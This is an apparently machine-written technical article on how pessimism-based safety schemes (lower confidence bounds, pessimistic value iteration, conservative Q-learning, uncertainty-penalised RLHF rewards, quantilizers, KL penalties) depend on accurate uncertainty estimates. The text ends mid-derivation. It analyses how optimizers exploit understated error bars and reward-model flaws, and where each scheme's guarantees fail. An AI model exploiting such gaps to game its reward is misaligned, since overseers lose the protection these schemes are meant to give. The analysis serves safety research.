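# How safety schemes built on pessimism depend on the quality of uncertainty estimates

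## Pessimism and the uncertainty estimates it relies on

In machine learning, pessimism means choosing actions using deliberately low estimates of their value, lowered most where the system is least certain. Engineers use it to keep a learning system from choosing actions that score well only because the score is wrong. This problem arises whenever the score is estimated from limited data. A hospital that wants to learn a treatment rule from old records cannot first try every rule on patients, and a chatbot developer cannot have people grade every possible answer. The size of the reduction usually comes from a second estimate, of how far off the first may be. If that second estimate is too small where the score is badly inflated, pessimism will not keep the system from choosing the wrong action.

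A reward is a number that measures how good an outcome is, and a policy is a rule, usually probabilistic, for choosing actions from what the system observes. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* builds a theory of decisions from rewards, policies and the posterior, which is the probability distribution over the unknown facts that Bayes' rule yields from the data. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty that comes from lack of data or knowledge. More data would reduce it, but no amount of data would make a fair coin predictable. Calibration is agreement, on average over some set of cases, between stated confidence and observed frequency. For example, if a forecaster is calibrated, it rains on 70% of the days for which the forecast gave a 70% chance of rain.

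Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to make an estimate and the cases it is applied to. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (Yin, Wang and Wang, 2025) counts it among the basic difficulties of learning from records, because records of mediocre behaviour may contain little about the best behaviour. An optimizer also causes distribution shift, because it moves toward high-scoring options whether or not the data contain anything like them.

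### Why the highest score tends to be too high

Suppose three projects are each worth exactly zero, and an analyst estimates the worth of each with an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation one. If the analyst picks the project with the highest estimate, that estimate will be 0.85 on average, even though the project is worth nothing. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and showed that it occurs even when each estimate is unbiased. A high estimate can come from a high value or a positive error, and picking the maximum selects for both.

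When the projects' true values lie further apart, the choice depends more on those values and less on luck in the estimates. The expected disappointment therefore shrinks, though more slowly than the original paper reported. For true values one standard deviation apart, Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the figure from 0.22 to 0.54 standard deviations, even though the analyst picks the right project 73% of the time.

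Searching over more options makes this worse. The expected maximum of N independent standard normal draws is at most √(2 log N) and approaches that value as N grows, a classical result that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses to analyze picking the best of N sampled outputs. With the same estimator, the winner's expected overestimate is about 2.5 standard deviations for 100 worthless options and about 3.2 for 1,000.

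These calculations use the same amount of noise for every option. In real data, the amount usually differs between options, and the noisiest ones are then chosen disproportionately often. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call the resulting error spurious correlation. The learned policy copies a course of action that earned a large reward in the records by chance.

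Systematic error can do the same damage, even in a model that passes the usual checks. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, simulated the assignment of refugees to cities in a world where no assignment rule could beat a random one. A standard method fitted a model to past outcomes, optimized the assignments against the model and then used model predictions to evaluate the result. It reported employment gains of around 60%. Published estimates for real refugee matching, which relied on the same kind of evaluation, ran from 22% to 75%. (One of the teams behind those estimates has since established gains with a method that needs no such model, so the simulation is evidence against the evaluation and not against refugee matching.)

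Bastani and colleagues constructed small examples in which the predicted gain is spurious and can be arbitrarily large despite the usual safeguards. In these examples, the model is stable, well calibrated and accurate on held-out data, the historical assignments are random, and learning and evaluation use separate data. One cause of the spurious gain is regularization, which pulls a model's predictions toward simple or small values to prevent overfitting. The resulting bias can be small across the historical data but large on the cases that a new policy favours.

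### Subtracting the uncertainty

The simplest remedy is to rank options by a lower confidence bound (LCB), which is the estimate minus a multiple of its uncertainty. In a simple example, the multiple is one, option A has a long record, and option B has a short one.

| Option | Estimate | True value | Reported width | LCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| B, honest width | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
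| B, understated width | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.85 |

Ranking by the plain estimate picks B. With the accurate width, the LCB rule picks A, 0.65 against 0.35. With the understated width, it picks B, 0.85 against 0.65, and loses 0.28. An optimizer with no pessimism would have made the same choice, but the LCB rule also gives B a supposedly cautious value of 0.85, more than twice its true value.

Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give a two-step argument for why the rule works when it does. First, the chosen option's true value is at least its lower bound. Second, that lower bound is the highest, so it is at least the best option's lower bound. The loss therefore cannot exceed the gap between the best option's true value and its lower bound, which is 0.68 − 0.65 = 0.03 here. A wide error bar on a bad option does not increase this limit. But the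 first step requires the lower bound to hold for the option the rule picks, and with the understated width it does not. B's error is 0.55 and its reported width is 0.10, so the excess error of 0.45 adds to the limit on the loss.

The widths need not be exact, since any width above 0.30 for B would have led the rule to choose A. But inflating every width can also lead to the wrong choice. If A's width were 0.40, both lower bounds would hold, but B would win by 0.35 to 0.30 and the loss would again be 0.28. Multiplying both reported widths, 0.05 and 0.10, by a common factor corrects the understated case only if the factor exceeds five, and a designer could not work out that threshold from the two widths alone. The rule needs an uncertainty estimate that is large wherever the error is large and still small for at least one good option.

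### Calibrated on average, wrong at the maximum

Suppose a system scores 1,000 candidates and gives each a correct two-sided 95% interval. About 50 intervals will miss the true value, and if the misses fall evenly on both sides, about 25 lower bounds will be above it. That error rate is exactly right on average, but an optimizer picks the candidate with the highest lower bound, which is more likely than a randomly chosen candidate to have one of the 25 inflated bounds.

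Picking the highest estimate favours candidates whose estimates are too high by luck, and this effect is stronger when the candidates' true values are close. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, simulated 100 candidates that all had a true value of zero, picked the highest estimate in each of 2,000 datasets and checked whether the ordinary 90% interval around it contained the true value. It did in 0.85% of the datasets. When one candidate was seven standard deviations better than the rest, the interval contained the true value in 88.8% of the datasets, because luck hardly influenced the choice. All candidates in this simulation had the same noise, and so the same interval width. A rule that picks the highest lower confidence bound (LCB) would therefore have subtracted the same amount from every estimate and picked the same winners.

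Calibration can also mislead when errors are unequal. Suppose 950 of the 1,000 candidates resemble A, with errors within 0.05, and 50 resemble B, with overestimates of 0.55. A system that reports a width of 0.05 for everything achieves exactly 95% coverage, but its lower bounds are far too high on the 50 cases that the optimizer will pick first. Simeone similarly notes that a forecaster who ignores all evidence and always gives the base rate is perfectly calibrated. Conformal prediction, a family of methods that produce intervals with guaranteed average coverage, has the same limitation. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) warns that coverage may fall far below the nominal rate for cases that someone has singled out as interesting.

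The stronger property is uniform coverage. Write f(x) for the true value of option x, f̂(x) for its estimate and w(x) for the width. Uniform coverage at level 1 − δ means

$$\Pr\big(|\hat f(x)-f(x)|\le w(x)\ \text{for all } x\big)\ \ge\ 1-\delta .$$

The words "for all x" are inside the probability, so uniform coverage means there is at least a 95% chance that every bound holds, including the one at whatever point the optimizer picks. Average calibration is weaker because it allows the bounds for 5% of the options to fail every time. *False Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) states the uniform condition for every pair of situation and action, and Jin and colleagues' formal guarantee for offline learning depends on a condition of this kind.

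For a finite list of candidates with well-understood errors, uniform coverage requires surprisingly little widening of the intervals. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted failure probability among the candidates. If the errors are normal with known standard deviations, a 95% interval grows from 1.96 standard deviations on each side to about 4.06 with 1,000 candidates and about 5.5 with a million. But a learned system must also estimate the standard deviations, often at points with no data nearby. If it wrongly estimates one to be near zero, making the interval two or three times wider does little to correct the error.

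Even intervals with uniform coverage can fail more often when the wrong candidate is chosen. In another simulation by Neufeld and colleagues, with one truly better candidate, Bonferroni intervals at the 90% level covered the winner's value 98.3% of the time overall, but only about 81% of the time in runs where a wrong candidate won. Limiting how often a bound fails also doesn't limit how badly it fails. Simeone treats limiting the severity of failures as a separate requirement, called safety.

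Deshpande and Kuleshov (2021), however, argue in *Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation Improves Bayesian Optimization* that average calibration is the right target for Bayesian optimization, a search method that uses a model's predictions and uncertainties to decide which point to measure next. Their searches reached the optimum in fewer steps on standard benchmark functions when they enforced it. This seems compatible with everything above, because the search measures each point it picks, so an overestimated point wastes one trial and the new measurement then corrects the model. A policy learned from fixed records gets no such correction before people use it, and if a trial does lasting harm, the measurement comes too late to prevent it.

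### Five schemes and what each rests on

Three of the schemes use an error bar directly. Conservative offline reinforcement learning learns a policy from a fixed set of recorded experience and lowers the estimated value of actions that are rare in those records. Its error bar must be accurate for the actions the learned policy prefers. Penalised rewards are used when a reward model, a learned function, scores outputs in place of human judgement. The system subtracts from each score a multiple of its uncertainty, often measured as the disagreement among several reward models, and this estimate must be accurate for the outputs that optimization finds. Safe exploration lets a system try a new input only if the lower confidence bound on that input's safety is above a threshold, so the bound must hold for inputs nobody has tried.

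The other two schemes have no uncertainty estimate in their formulas. They hold the system close to a base policy, a learned model of some trusted policy, such as the behaviour of careful people. A KL penalty subtracts from the reward an amount proportional to the KL divergence, the expected log ratio of the new policy's probabilities to the base policy's, so the system is penalised for favouring actions that are improbable under the base policy. Quantilization draws an action at random from the best fraction q of the base policy's actions instead of searching for the single best one. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the appeal, which is that drawing from the top 10% does, in expectation, at most ten times as much harm as following the base distribution.

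Quantilizers and KL penalties also depend on uncertainty, through the probabilities that the base policy gives to unfamiliar actions. Suppose the trusted people would never take a certain action in a situation missing from their records. A model trained on those records has no evidence that they would never take it, and gives it a probability of one in 1,000. If a mistaken score ranks the action at the top, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 takes it one time in ten. A KL-penalised system can take it every time, incurring a single penalty of log 1,000, or about 6.9, which is weighed against the reward. If the reference were the trusted people's actual policy, the quantilizer would never take the action and the penalty for taking it would be infinite.

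A better imitator may not close this gap. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that an ideal Bayesian imitator in a novel setting must give real probability to many actions the demonstrator would never take, because it does not know enough to rule them out. An optimizer can then exploit that probability. Greater uncertainty about an unfamiliar action, even when honest, therefore lowers the action's score in schemes that use error bars, but in schemes that use a base policy it gives the action more probability and so reduces the penalty for taking it.

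An overconfident base policy causes a different problem. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) describes an experiment that held the average behaviour of a learned base policy fixed while shrinking the spread of actions around it. As the spread approached zero, the KL terms exploded, training became unstable and the system's rewards stagnated or collapsed.

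## Proofs for offline learning and penalised rewards

The argument for picking the option with the highest lower bound covered a single choice. A course of treatment involves many, and an error in valuing one step spreads to the values of earlier steps. Jin and colleagues extended the argument to sequences of decisions, and their proof shows where the error bars have to be right.

### Pessimistic value iteration

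An episode has H steps. At step h the system observes a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward between 0 and 1 and moves to a new state. Let V̂ₕ₊₁ be the system's estimate of the total reward still to come from the next state onward. The true one-step backup of this estimate is the expected immediate reward plus the expected value of V̂ₕ₊₁ at the next state:

$$(\mathbb B_h\hat V_{h+1})(s,a)=\mathbb E\big[r_h+\hat V_{h+1}(s_{h+1})\mid s_h=s,\ a_h=a\big].$$

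The system cannot compute this expectation, so it estimates the backup from the records. Write 𝔹̂ₕ for the estimated version. A ξ-uncertainty quantifier is a set of widths Γₕ(s,a) that satisfies

$$\Pr\Big(\big|(\hat{\mathbb B}_h\hat V_{h+1})(s,a)-(\mathbb B_h\hat V_{h+1})(s,a)\big|\le \Gamma_h(s,a)\ \text{for all } s,a,h\Big)\ \ge\ 1-\xi .$$

This is uniform coverage, but the system learned V̂ₕ₊₁ from the same records it now uses to estimate the backup, so a width that would be valid for a fixed prediction target may be too small here.

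Pessimistic value iteration then works backward from the end of the episode:

1. Set the value after the last step to zero.
2. At step h, estimate the backup and compute the width for every state and action.
3. Subtract the width from the estimated backup and clip the result to between 0 and H − h + 1, the possible range of the remaining reward. Call this Q̂ₕ(s,a).
4. In each state, choose the action with the highest Q̂ₕ, and use that number as V̂ₕ(s).
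5. Move back one step and repeat.

Write π̂ for the resulting policy and π* for the optimal one. Regret is the difference between their true values. Whenever all the widths hold,

$$V^{\pi^*}-V^{\hat\pi}\ \le\ 2\,\mathbb E_{\pi^*}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H}\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\Big].$$

The expectation is taken over the path that the optimal policy would take, so widths off that path do not affect the bound. Similarly, a wide error bar on a bad option did not matter for a single choice.

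Jin and colleagues also construct widths that provably meet the definition, for problems in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear in a known vector of d features, φ(s,a). The widths are

$$\Gamma_h(s,a)=b\,\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi(s,a)},$$

where Λₕ adds up the feature vectors in the records, each multiplied by its own transpose, plus the identity matrix. If every state and action has its own feature, the width becomes b/√(N+1), where N is the number of records of that pair. A pair with 99 records then has a tenth of the width of a pair with none.

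The multiplier b grows in proportion to d and H, apart from logarithmic factors. Part of b compensates for the statistical dependence created by reusing records across steps. Giving each step its own share of the records removes that dependence and reduces the growth from d to √d, but leaves fewer records per step. Jin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case, because their lower bound on regret matches their upper bound except for b and constant factors. They assume only that the rewards and transitions in the records come from the process in question, so the records need not cover every action. The linear structure and known features let them compute a valid width for a pair with no records.

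### Where the proof uses uniform coverage

Define the valuation error as the true backup minus the pessimistic estimate:

$$\iota_h(s,a)=(\mathbb B_h\hat V_{h+1})(s,a)-\hat Q_h(s,a).$$

It is positive where the system undervalues an action and negative where it overvalues one. Regret then splits exactly into three parts:

$$V^{\pi^*}-V^{\hat\pi}=-\sum_h\mathbb E_{\hat\pi}[\iota_h]+\sum_h\mathbb E_{\pi^*}[\iota_h]+\sum_h\mathbb E_{\pi^*}\big[\langle\hat Q_h,\ \pi^*_h-\hat\pi_h\rangle\big].$$

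The last sum compares the average Q̂ₕ of the actions the two policies would take in the same state. It is never positive, because π̂ takes the action with the highest Q̂ₕ. When the widths hold, the valuation error lies between 0 and 2Γₕ everywhere, because the pessimistic estimate is never above the true backup and is below it by at most one Γₕ for the estimation error plus another for the subtraction. The sum along the learned policy's path therefore cannot add to regret, and the sum along the optimal path is at most twice the sum of the widths along that path.

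The widths must hold everywhere because the learned policy depends on the same records as the errors do, and nobody can say in advance which states and actions it will reach. The optimal policy does not depend on the records, so its part of the bound would only need the widths to hold along one fixed path.

### When the widths fail

Suppose now that some widths are too small. Define the excess error as

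$$e_h(s,a)=\max\Big\{0,\ \big|(\hat{\mathbb B}_h\hat V_{h+1})(s,a)-(\mathbb B_h\hat V_{h+1})(s,a)\big|-\Gamma_h(s,a)\Big\}.$$

Jin and colleagues do not state a theorem for this case, but one follows from their decomposition in a few lines. By definition, the estimation error is at most Γₕ + eₕ at every point. After the subtraction, the estimate can be at most eₕ above the true backup and at most 2Γₕ + eₕ below it. Clipping preserves both limits, because the true backup always lies within the clipping range. So the valuation error lies between −eₕ and 2Γₕ + eₕ, and substituting this into the decomposition gives

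$$V^{\pi^*}-V^{\hat\pi}\ \le\ 2\sum_h\mathbb E_{\pi^*}[\Gamma_h]+\sum_h\mathbb E_{\pi^*}[e_h]+\sum_h\mathbb E_{\hat\pi}[e_h].$$

Tracking the sign of each error tightens this result slightly, because only underestimates that exceed the width matter along the optimal path, and only overestimates that exceed it matter along the learned path.

The term for the learned path is the more dangerous one because maximising steers the policy toward overvalued actions, as with the 1,000 candidates earlier. Suppose 1,000 treatments have true values within 0.4 of each other. Ten have lower bounds 0.5 above their true values, and the rest have lower bounds no higher than their true values. The average excess error is only 0.005, but each of the ten outranks all 990 others, so the system will pick one of them. The excess error at its choice is then 0.5, a hundred times the average.

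In longer problems, the excess errors add up over the steps, so an excess of 0.05 at each of 20 steps raises the bound on regret by 1. The policy also tends to move toward these errors, because an inflated value in one state raises the estimated value of every action that leads there.

Jiang and Xie find the same dependence on the learned policy's path when they analyse value learning without pessimism. The guarantee there requires records that cover whatever the learned policy does. Nobody knows this beforehand, so theorists usually assume that the records cover every policy under consideration. This assumption can be impractical. If two actions are available at each of 20 steps and every sequence leads somewhere different, the records must cover more than a million sequences. Valid widths make the assumption unnecessary, but wherever the widths fail, the result again depends on what the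 records contain about the learned policy's path.

The bound describes the worst case, and the actual result can be better because an understated width does no harm on an action that the policy never takes. A designer also cannot compute the bound from the records, because the excess error depends on the true backup, which is unknown.

### Widths that are too small, too large or wrongly ranked

The earlier example with options A and B shows how each kind of mistake affects the bound. A is estimated at 0.70 and has a true value of 0.68, while B is estimated at 0.95 and has a true value of 0.40.

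| Widths | A's width | B's width | Choice | Value reported | Twice A's width | Excess error of choice | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate | 0.05 | 0.60 | A | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Too small on B | 0.05 | 0.10 | B | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Too large on A | 0.40 | 0.60 | B | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.28 |
| Wrongly ranked | 0.40 | 0.10 | B | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.28 |

If the width is too small, the system is no longer safe, because it reports 0.85 for an option worth 0.40. If the width is too large, the reported value of 0.35 is a true lower bound, but the system performs worse because it passes over A. Wrongly ranked widths cause both problems. The actual loss is the same in the last three rows only because there are two options. With more options, a large excess error could lead to a far worse choice.

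Large widths do not necessarily make the system cautious either. If every width is larger than H, clipping sets every value to zero, all actions tie, and an arbitrary tie-breaking rule chooses the treatment. The reported value of zero is a correct lower bound, but the policy may be terrible. To get cautious behaviour here, a designer would have to add something else, such as a fallback to the recorded behaviour.

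Deng, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Spurious Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (also circulated as *False Correlation Reduction*), extend the decomposition to problems with no fixed end, in which later rewards count for less. They note that the tightest possible width is the estimation error itself. This error cannot be calculated for neural networks, so they use the standard deviation among several value networks, but report that such ensembles do not give good enough estimates on their own.

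### Methods with no explicit error bar

Conservative Q-learning, which Kumar, Zhou, Tucker and Levine introduced in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), does not compute a width. It changes the training loss instead. Besides fitting the usual backup, training pushes down the values of actions that the current policy favours and pushes up the values of actions in the records. A weight α sets the strength of this extra term. If the values form a table, so that each can change without affecting the others, minimising the loss gives

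$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a)=y(s,a)-\alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_D(a\mid s)}-1\right),$$

where y is the ordinary estimated backup, π is the current policy and π_D gives the frequency of each action in the records. The quantity after the minus sign plays the part of the error bar. It can be negative for an individual action, but its average over the policy's own actions is α Σ(π − π_D)²/π_D, which never is. The method therefore aims for a lower bound on the policy's value in each state and not on the value of every action.

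Suppose the records contain a rare action 10% of the time and a common one 90% of the time, and the learned policy reverses these proportions. The rare action gets a penalty of 8α and the common one a bonus of about 0.9α, so the average penalty over the policy's actions is about 7.1α. If the backup overestimates the rare action by 0.5 and is exact for the common one, the policy's estimated value is 0.45 too high, and α must be at least 0.063 to cancel the error. If the policy takes the rare action only 20% of the time, the overestimate shrinks to 0.10, but the average penalty falls to 0.11α, so α must be at least 0.9.

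The guarantee of Kumar and colleagues assumes that the penalty weight α is large enough relative to the sampling error. How large it must be depends on how far off the estimates are, which is the information an error bar would supply. The penalty also depends on an action's share of the records, not on how many records there are. With a fixed α, an action that makes up 10% of 30 records gets the same penalty as one that makes up 10% of 30,000, although its estimate is much noisier. In a neural network, unlike in a table, lowering the value of one action also changes the values of others.

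Bellman-consistent pessimism, which Jiang and Xie describe in their survey, starts with a set of candidate value functions. For each policy, it keeps every candidate whose values at successive steps agree on the records to within a tolerance ε₀. It scores the policy by the lowest starting value that any remaining candidate gives, then selects the policy with the highest score. A policy's true value function is perfectly consistent from step to step, so it remains in the set if it was among the original candidates and ε₀ allows for sampling noise. The score then cannot exceed the policy's true value.

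Let γ be the factor by which rewards shrink in importance with each step. Compared with any given policy, the selected policy loses at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{C}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{2\varepsilon_0},$$

apart from constant factors, where C is the largest ratio between how often the comparison policy visits a state and action and how often the records contain them. Quadrupling the tolerance doubles this limit, while too small a tolerance may exclude the true value function and invalidate the lower bound. The right tolerance depends on the number of records, the number of candidate functions and the number of policies. It is another uncertainty estimate, although it applies to a whole set of functions instead of a single state and action.

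The method relies on two assumptions about the candidates. The first is that they include the true value function of every policy under consideration, which makes the lower bound valid. If this fails, the method loses its safety guarantee. The second, called Bellman completeness, is that the candidates also include the one-step backup of every candidate under the comparison policy, which is needed for the bound to be tight. If only this fails, the method remains safe but may perform poorly. Using a larger network helps with the first assumption but can make the second harder to satisfy, because the candidates must also include the backup of each one added.

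Steier's survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) concludes that existing offline guarantees assume the model class contains the truth exactly, and that theorists still understand little about what happens when it does not. Even a class that contains the truth may not be enough. Jiang and Xie describe a classical example in which an ordinary method of fitting values step by step diverges despite unlimited data, exact optimization and a one-parameter model that can represent the right answer.

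Neither kind of proof holds for practical versions that use neural networks. Implementations of Bellman-consistent pessimism usually fit the later steps first and then hold them fixed, so pessimism about the starting value has little effect on them. Implementations of pessimistic value iteration often put the last layer of a neural network into the linear width formula as if it were φ. The formula gives a small width to any input whose features resemble those in the records, so if the network maps an unfamiliar state to such features, the width is small however wrong the estimated value is.

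### Pessimistic rewards for language models

When developers train a language model against a reward model, the uncertain quantity is the score of an answer. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that several common ways of lowering uncertain scores are cases of one formula. Let p be the distribution that represents the system's beliefs about the reward r of a given answer. The pessimistic reward is

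$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\mathbb E_{p}\big[\exp(-r/\beta)\big].$$

To derive it, imagine an adversary who replaces p with a less favourable distribution q but pays β times the KL divergence of q from p for doing so. The adversary's best result is

$$\tilde r=\min_{q}\Big\{\mathbb E_q[r]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\Big\},$$

and the minimising q is proportional to p(r)exp(−r/β), which shifts probability toward low rewards. When β is very large, changing the distribution costs too much and the formula gives the mean. As β approaches zero, it gives the worst reward that p allows, which for an ensemble of reward models is the lowest score from any member. If p is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the result is exactly

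$$\tilde r=\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

This is the familiar rule of subtracting a multiple of the variance, with the multiple set to 1/(2β). Hahami and colleagues use the same β as in the KL penalty on the policy, which leaves one fewer parameter to tune, though they acknowledge the two values could differ.

The penalty for uncertainty comes from the decision to guard against an adversary, not from Bayesian reasoning alone. Hahami and colleagues also derive a reward by averaging over the uncertainty in a standard Bayesian model of control, and this reverses the sign. The score becomes μ + σ²/(2β), so uncertain answers score higher.

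The variance rule is very sensitive to an understated σ. With β = 0.1, a true σ of 0.2 gives a penalty of 0.04/0.2 = 0.2. If σ is estimated at 0.05 instead, the penalty is 0.0025/0.2 = 0.0125. Understating σ by a factor of four therefore shrinks the penalty by a factor of sixteen, whereas a penalty equal to a fixed multiple of σ would shrink only by a factor of four. The ideal KL-penalised policy weights each answer by exp(r̃/β), so lowering the penalty by 0.1875 makes the answer about 6.5 times as likely, relative to other answers, as it would be with the correct σ.

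Even when σ is correct, the penalty equals σ/(2β) standard deviations, whereas an ordinary lower confidence bound subtracts a fixed number of them. With β = 0.1, the penalty is one standard deviation when σ = 0.2 but only a quarter of one when σ = 0.05. For an answer with σ = 0.05, the true reward is below the penalised reward 40% of the time. An optimizer searching through many such answers can easily find some whose penalised rewards are still too high.

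The formula does guarantee that the expected reward under the true distribution is at least r̃ minus β times the KL divergence of that distribution from p, because r̃ is a minimum over all distributions q. Suppose the true distribution is normal with the reported σ but a mean 0.2 lower than reported. If the reported σ is 0.2, the KL divergence is 0.5 and the guarantee weakens by 0.05. If the reported σ is 0.05, the divergence is 8 and the guarantee weakens by 0.8. An overconfident posterior therefore both shrinks the penalty and makes the guarantee nearly worthless.

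With an ensemble, the system has to estimate σ from a few scores. For example, suppose eight of ten reward models score an answer 1 and two score it 0. The mean is 0.8. At β = 1, the exact formula gives 0.70 and the variance rule gives 0.71. At β = 0.1, the exact formula gives 0.16 and the variance rule gives −0.09, which is below the lowest score any model gave. But if all ten models wrongly score the answer 1, the variance is zero, and the mean, the worst case and the variance rule all return 1.

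Variance estimates from small ensembles are also imprecise. Hahami and colleagues calculate a relative error of about 71% for five members, assuming normally distributed scores. They suggest that tuning the variance multiplier by hand may compensate for miscalibration. Fixing the multiplier at 1/(2β) removes that compensation, so the estimated variance has to track the true epistemic uncertainty.

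### Guarantees for penalised rewards

Two recent papers prove that pessimism works for learning from human preferences, under assumptions that a deployed language model does not meet. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) split the preference data into separate parts, train one policy on each part and combine the policies by a worst-case rule, so that an answer gets a high probability only if every policy supports it. For finite tables of prompts and answers, the paper proves a guarantee that depends only on how well the data cover the comparison policy.

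A simplified calculation shows why it helps to train each ensemble member on separate data. If each member has a 50% chance of overestimating a given answer, independently of the others, all L members overestimate it with probability 2⁻ᴸ. For a million prompt-answer pairs, 25 members would keep the chance of even one such failure below 5%. But each member would then be trained on only a twenty-fifth of the data, so its standard error would be about five times as large.

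The argument depends on the members making independent errors. In their experiments, Barla and colleagues train the members as small add-ons to a single base model. Any errors that come from this shared model are not independent, even if the members are trained on separate preference data. The theory also uses a safety margin that grows with the uncertainty of each comparison, but the experiments treat this margin as a tuning parameter.

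Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, study a system that generates several answers and returns the one whose reward has the highest lower confidence bound. They prove an upper bound on the system's expected loss compared with a policy that knows the true rewards. This bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of human comparisons. Their model allows annotators to differ in reliability but assumes that the reward is linear in known features and that the comparisons vary in every feature direction.

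That second assumption excludes the case that matters most for an optimizer, an answer that differs from the training data in a direction the comparisons never tested. Jin and colleagues' widths would be large for such an answer. If developers take the features from the last layer of a pretrained model, as Liu and colleagues suggest, the guarantee also requires the true reward to be linear in those features.

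*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) presents a related method that penalises distance instead of disagreement. The method trains a reward model with a compressed internal representation that discards information irrelevant to human preferences. It then penalises answers whose representations lie far from those of the language model's answers before reinforcement learning. The paper shows that this is equivalent to a pessimistic objective within that representation. The distance has nearly the same mathematical form as Jin and colleagues' linear width.

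Across four language models and fifteen datasets, Miao and colleagues found that answers exploiting the reward model's errors were distant outliers, which supports using distance as a warning sign. But a flaw that shows up only in the discarded information does not add to the distance, so the penalty cannot detect it.

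## Proofs for KL penalties and quantilization

Quantilizers and KL penalties limit how far the optimized policy can move from a base policy, rather than relying on an error bar that could be too small. Their guarantees therefore hold only if bad actions are rare under the base policy and the limit is strict enough to keep them rare.

### The quantilizer's bound

Write π₀(a) for the probability that the base policy gives to action a, and U(a) for the action's score. A quantilizer with fraction q works as follows:

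1. Rank the actions by score, highest first.
2. Go down the list until the base probabilities of the actions passed add up to at least q. The last of these is the cut-off action.
3. Choose each action above the cut-off with probability π₀(a)/q.
4. Choose the cut-off action with whatever probability remains, and never choose anything below it.

Write Q for the resulting distribution. No action becomes more than 1/q times likelier than under the base policy:

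$$Q(a)\ \le\ \frac{\pi_0(a)}{q}.$$

Each action above the cut-off has probability exactly π₀(a)/q, which is the limit. The cut-off action gets the remaining probability, which is at most π₀(a)/q because giving it that much would bring the total to at least 1.

Summing over actions extends the 1/q bound to any set of actions, and to the expected value of any cost that is never negative. MIRI gives the example of a system told to make money on the stock market, with no incentive to avoid causing a crash. If one in a million of the base policy's trading plans would cause a crash, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks such a plan at most one time in 10,000. The proof doesn't depend on the score, so this holds even if the plans that cause crashes score highest.

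Taylor also proved that no other rule does better under the same restriction. If a designer wants every possible non-negative cost to grow by a factor of at most 1/q, no single action may become more than 1/q times as likely, because the cost might fall on that action alone. Under that limit, the best rule makes the highest-scoring actions 1/q times as likely and excludes the rest, as a quantilizer does.

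The guarantee weakens if the score also omits benefits. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits true performance into the score and a hidden part that the designer left out. If the hidden part averages at least −k under the base policy and never exceeds c, the quantilizer's expected performance is at least

$$\mathbb E_Q[U]-\frac{k}{q}-\Big(\frac1q-1\Big)c .$$

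With k = q = 0.01, the loss from the hidden part is at most 1 if c is 0, but can reach 100 if c is 1, because harms and benefits may cancel out under the base policy while the top-scoring actions are all harmful. If the hidden benefits have no upper limit, only pure imitation still has a guarantee.

The factor also depends on what the system quantilizes. Applying q = 0.1 to whole plans makes no plan more than ten times as likely, but applying it separately at each of six steps can make a particular sequence a million times as likely. If the steps are independent and each does its own harm, the expected total harm still grows at most tenfold, but harm that requires a particular combination of steps can grow a millionfold.

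### Errors in a learned base policy

Write τ for the trusted policy that the base policy copies. The total variation distance between two policies is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. If this distance is ε and the trusted policy causes a bad event with probability p, the learned copy causes it with probability at most p + ε. The quantilizer's bound becomes

$$Q(\text{bad event})\ \le\ \frac{p+\varepsilon}{q}.$$

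When ε and q are both 0.01, the right-hand side is at least 1 even if p is zero, so the bound rules nothing out. This worst case can happen if the copy has moved 1% of its probability onto an action that the trusted policy never takes, and the score ranks that action first. The quantilizer then takes that action every time.

Holding the risk to 1% with q = 0.01 requires p + ε to be at most 0.0001. Each tenfold cut in q makes the optimization stronger but requires the error in the copy to be ten times smaller.

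A designer could instead measure how often the learned policy itself misbehaves. About 30,000 samples without a bad output would give 95% confidence that the rate of bad outputs is below 0.0001. However, someone would have to recognise every bad output, and the result would apply only to situations like those sampled. Carey adds that a trained quantilizer only approximates Q, which is a further gap between the theorem and practice.

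### What a KL budget allows

Suppose a policy π must stay within a KL divergence of b from the base policy. The unit is the nat, the one that goes with natural logarithms. Let a bad event have probability p under the base policy and x under π. Sorting all outcomes into "bad" and "not bad" cannot increase the divergence, so

$$x\log\frac{x}{p}+(1-x)\log\frac{1-x}{1-p}\ \le\ b.$$

The left side is at least x log(1/p) minus the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability x, and this entropy is at most log 2. Rearranging gives

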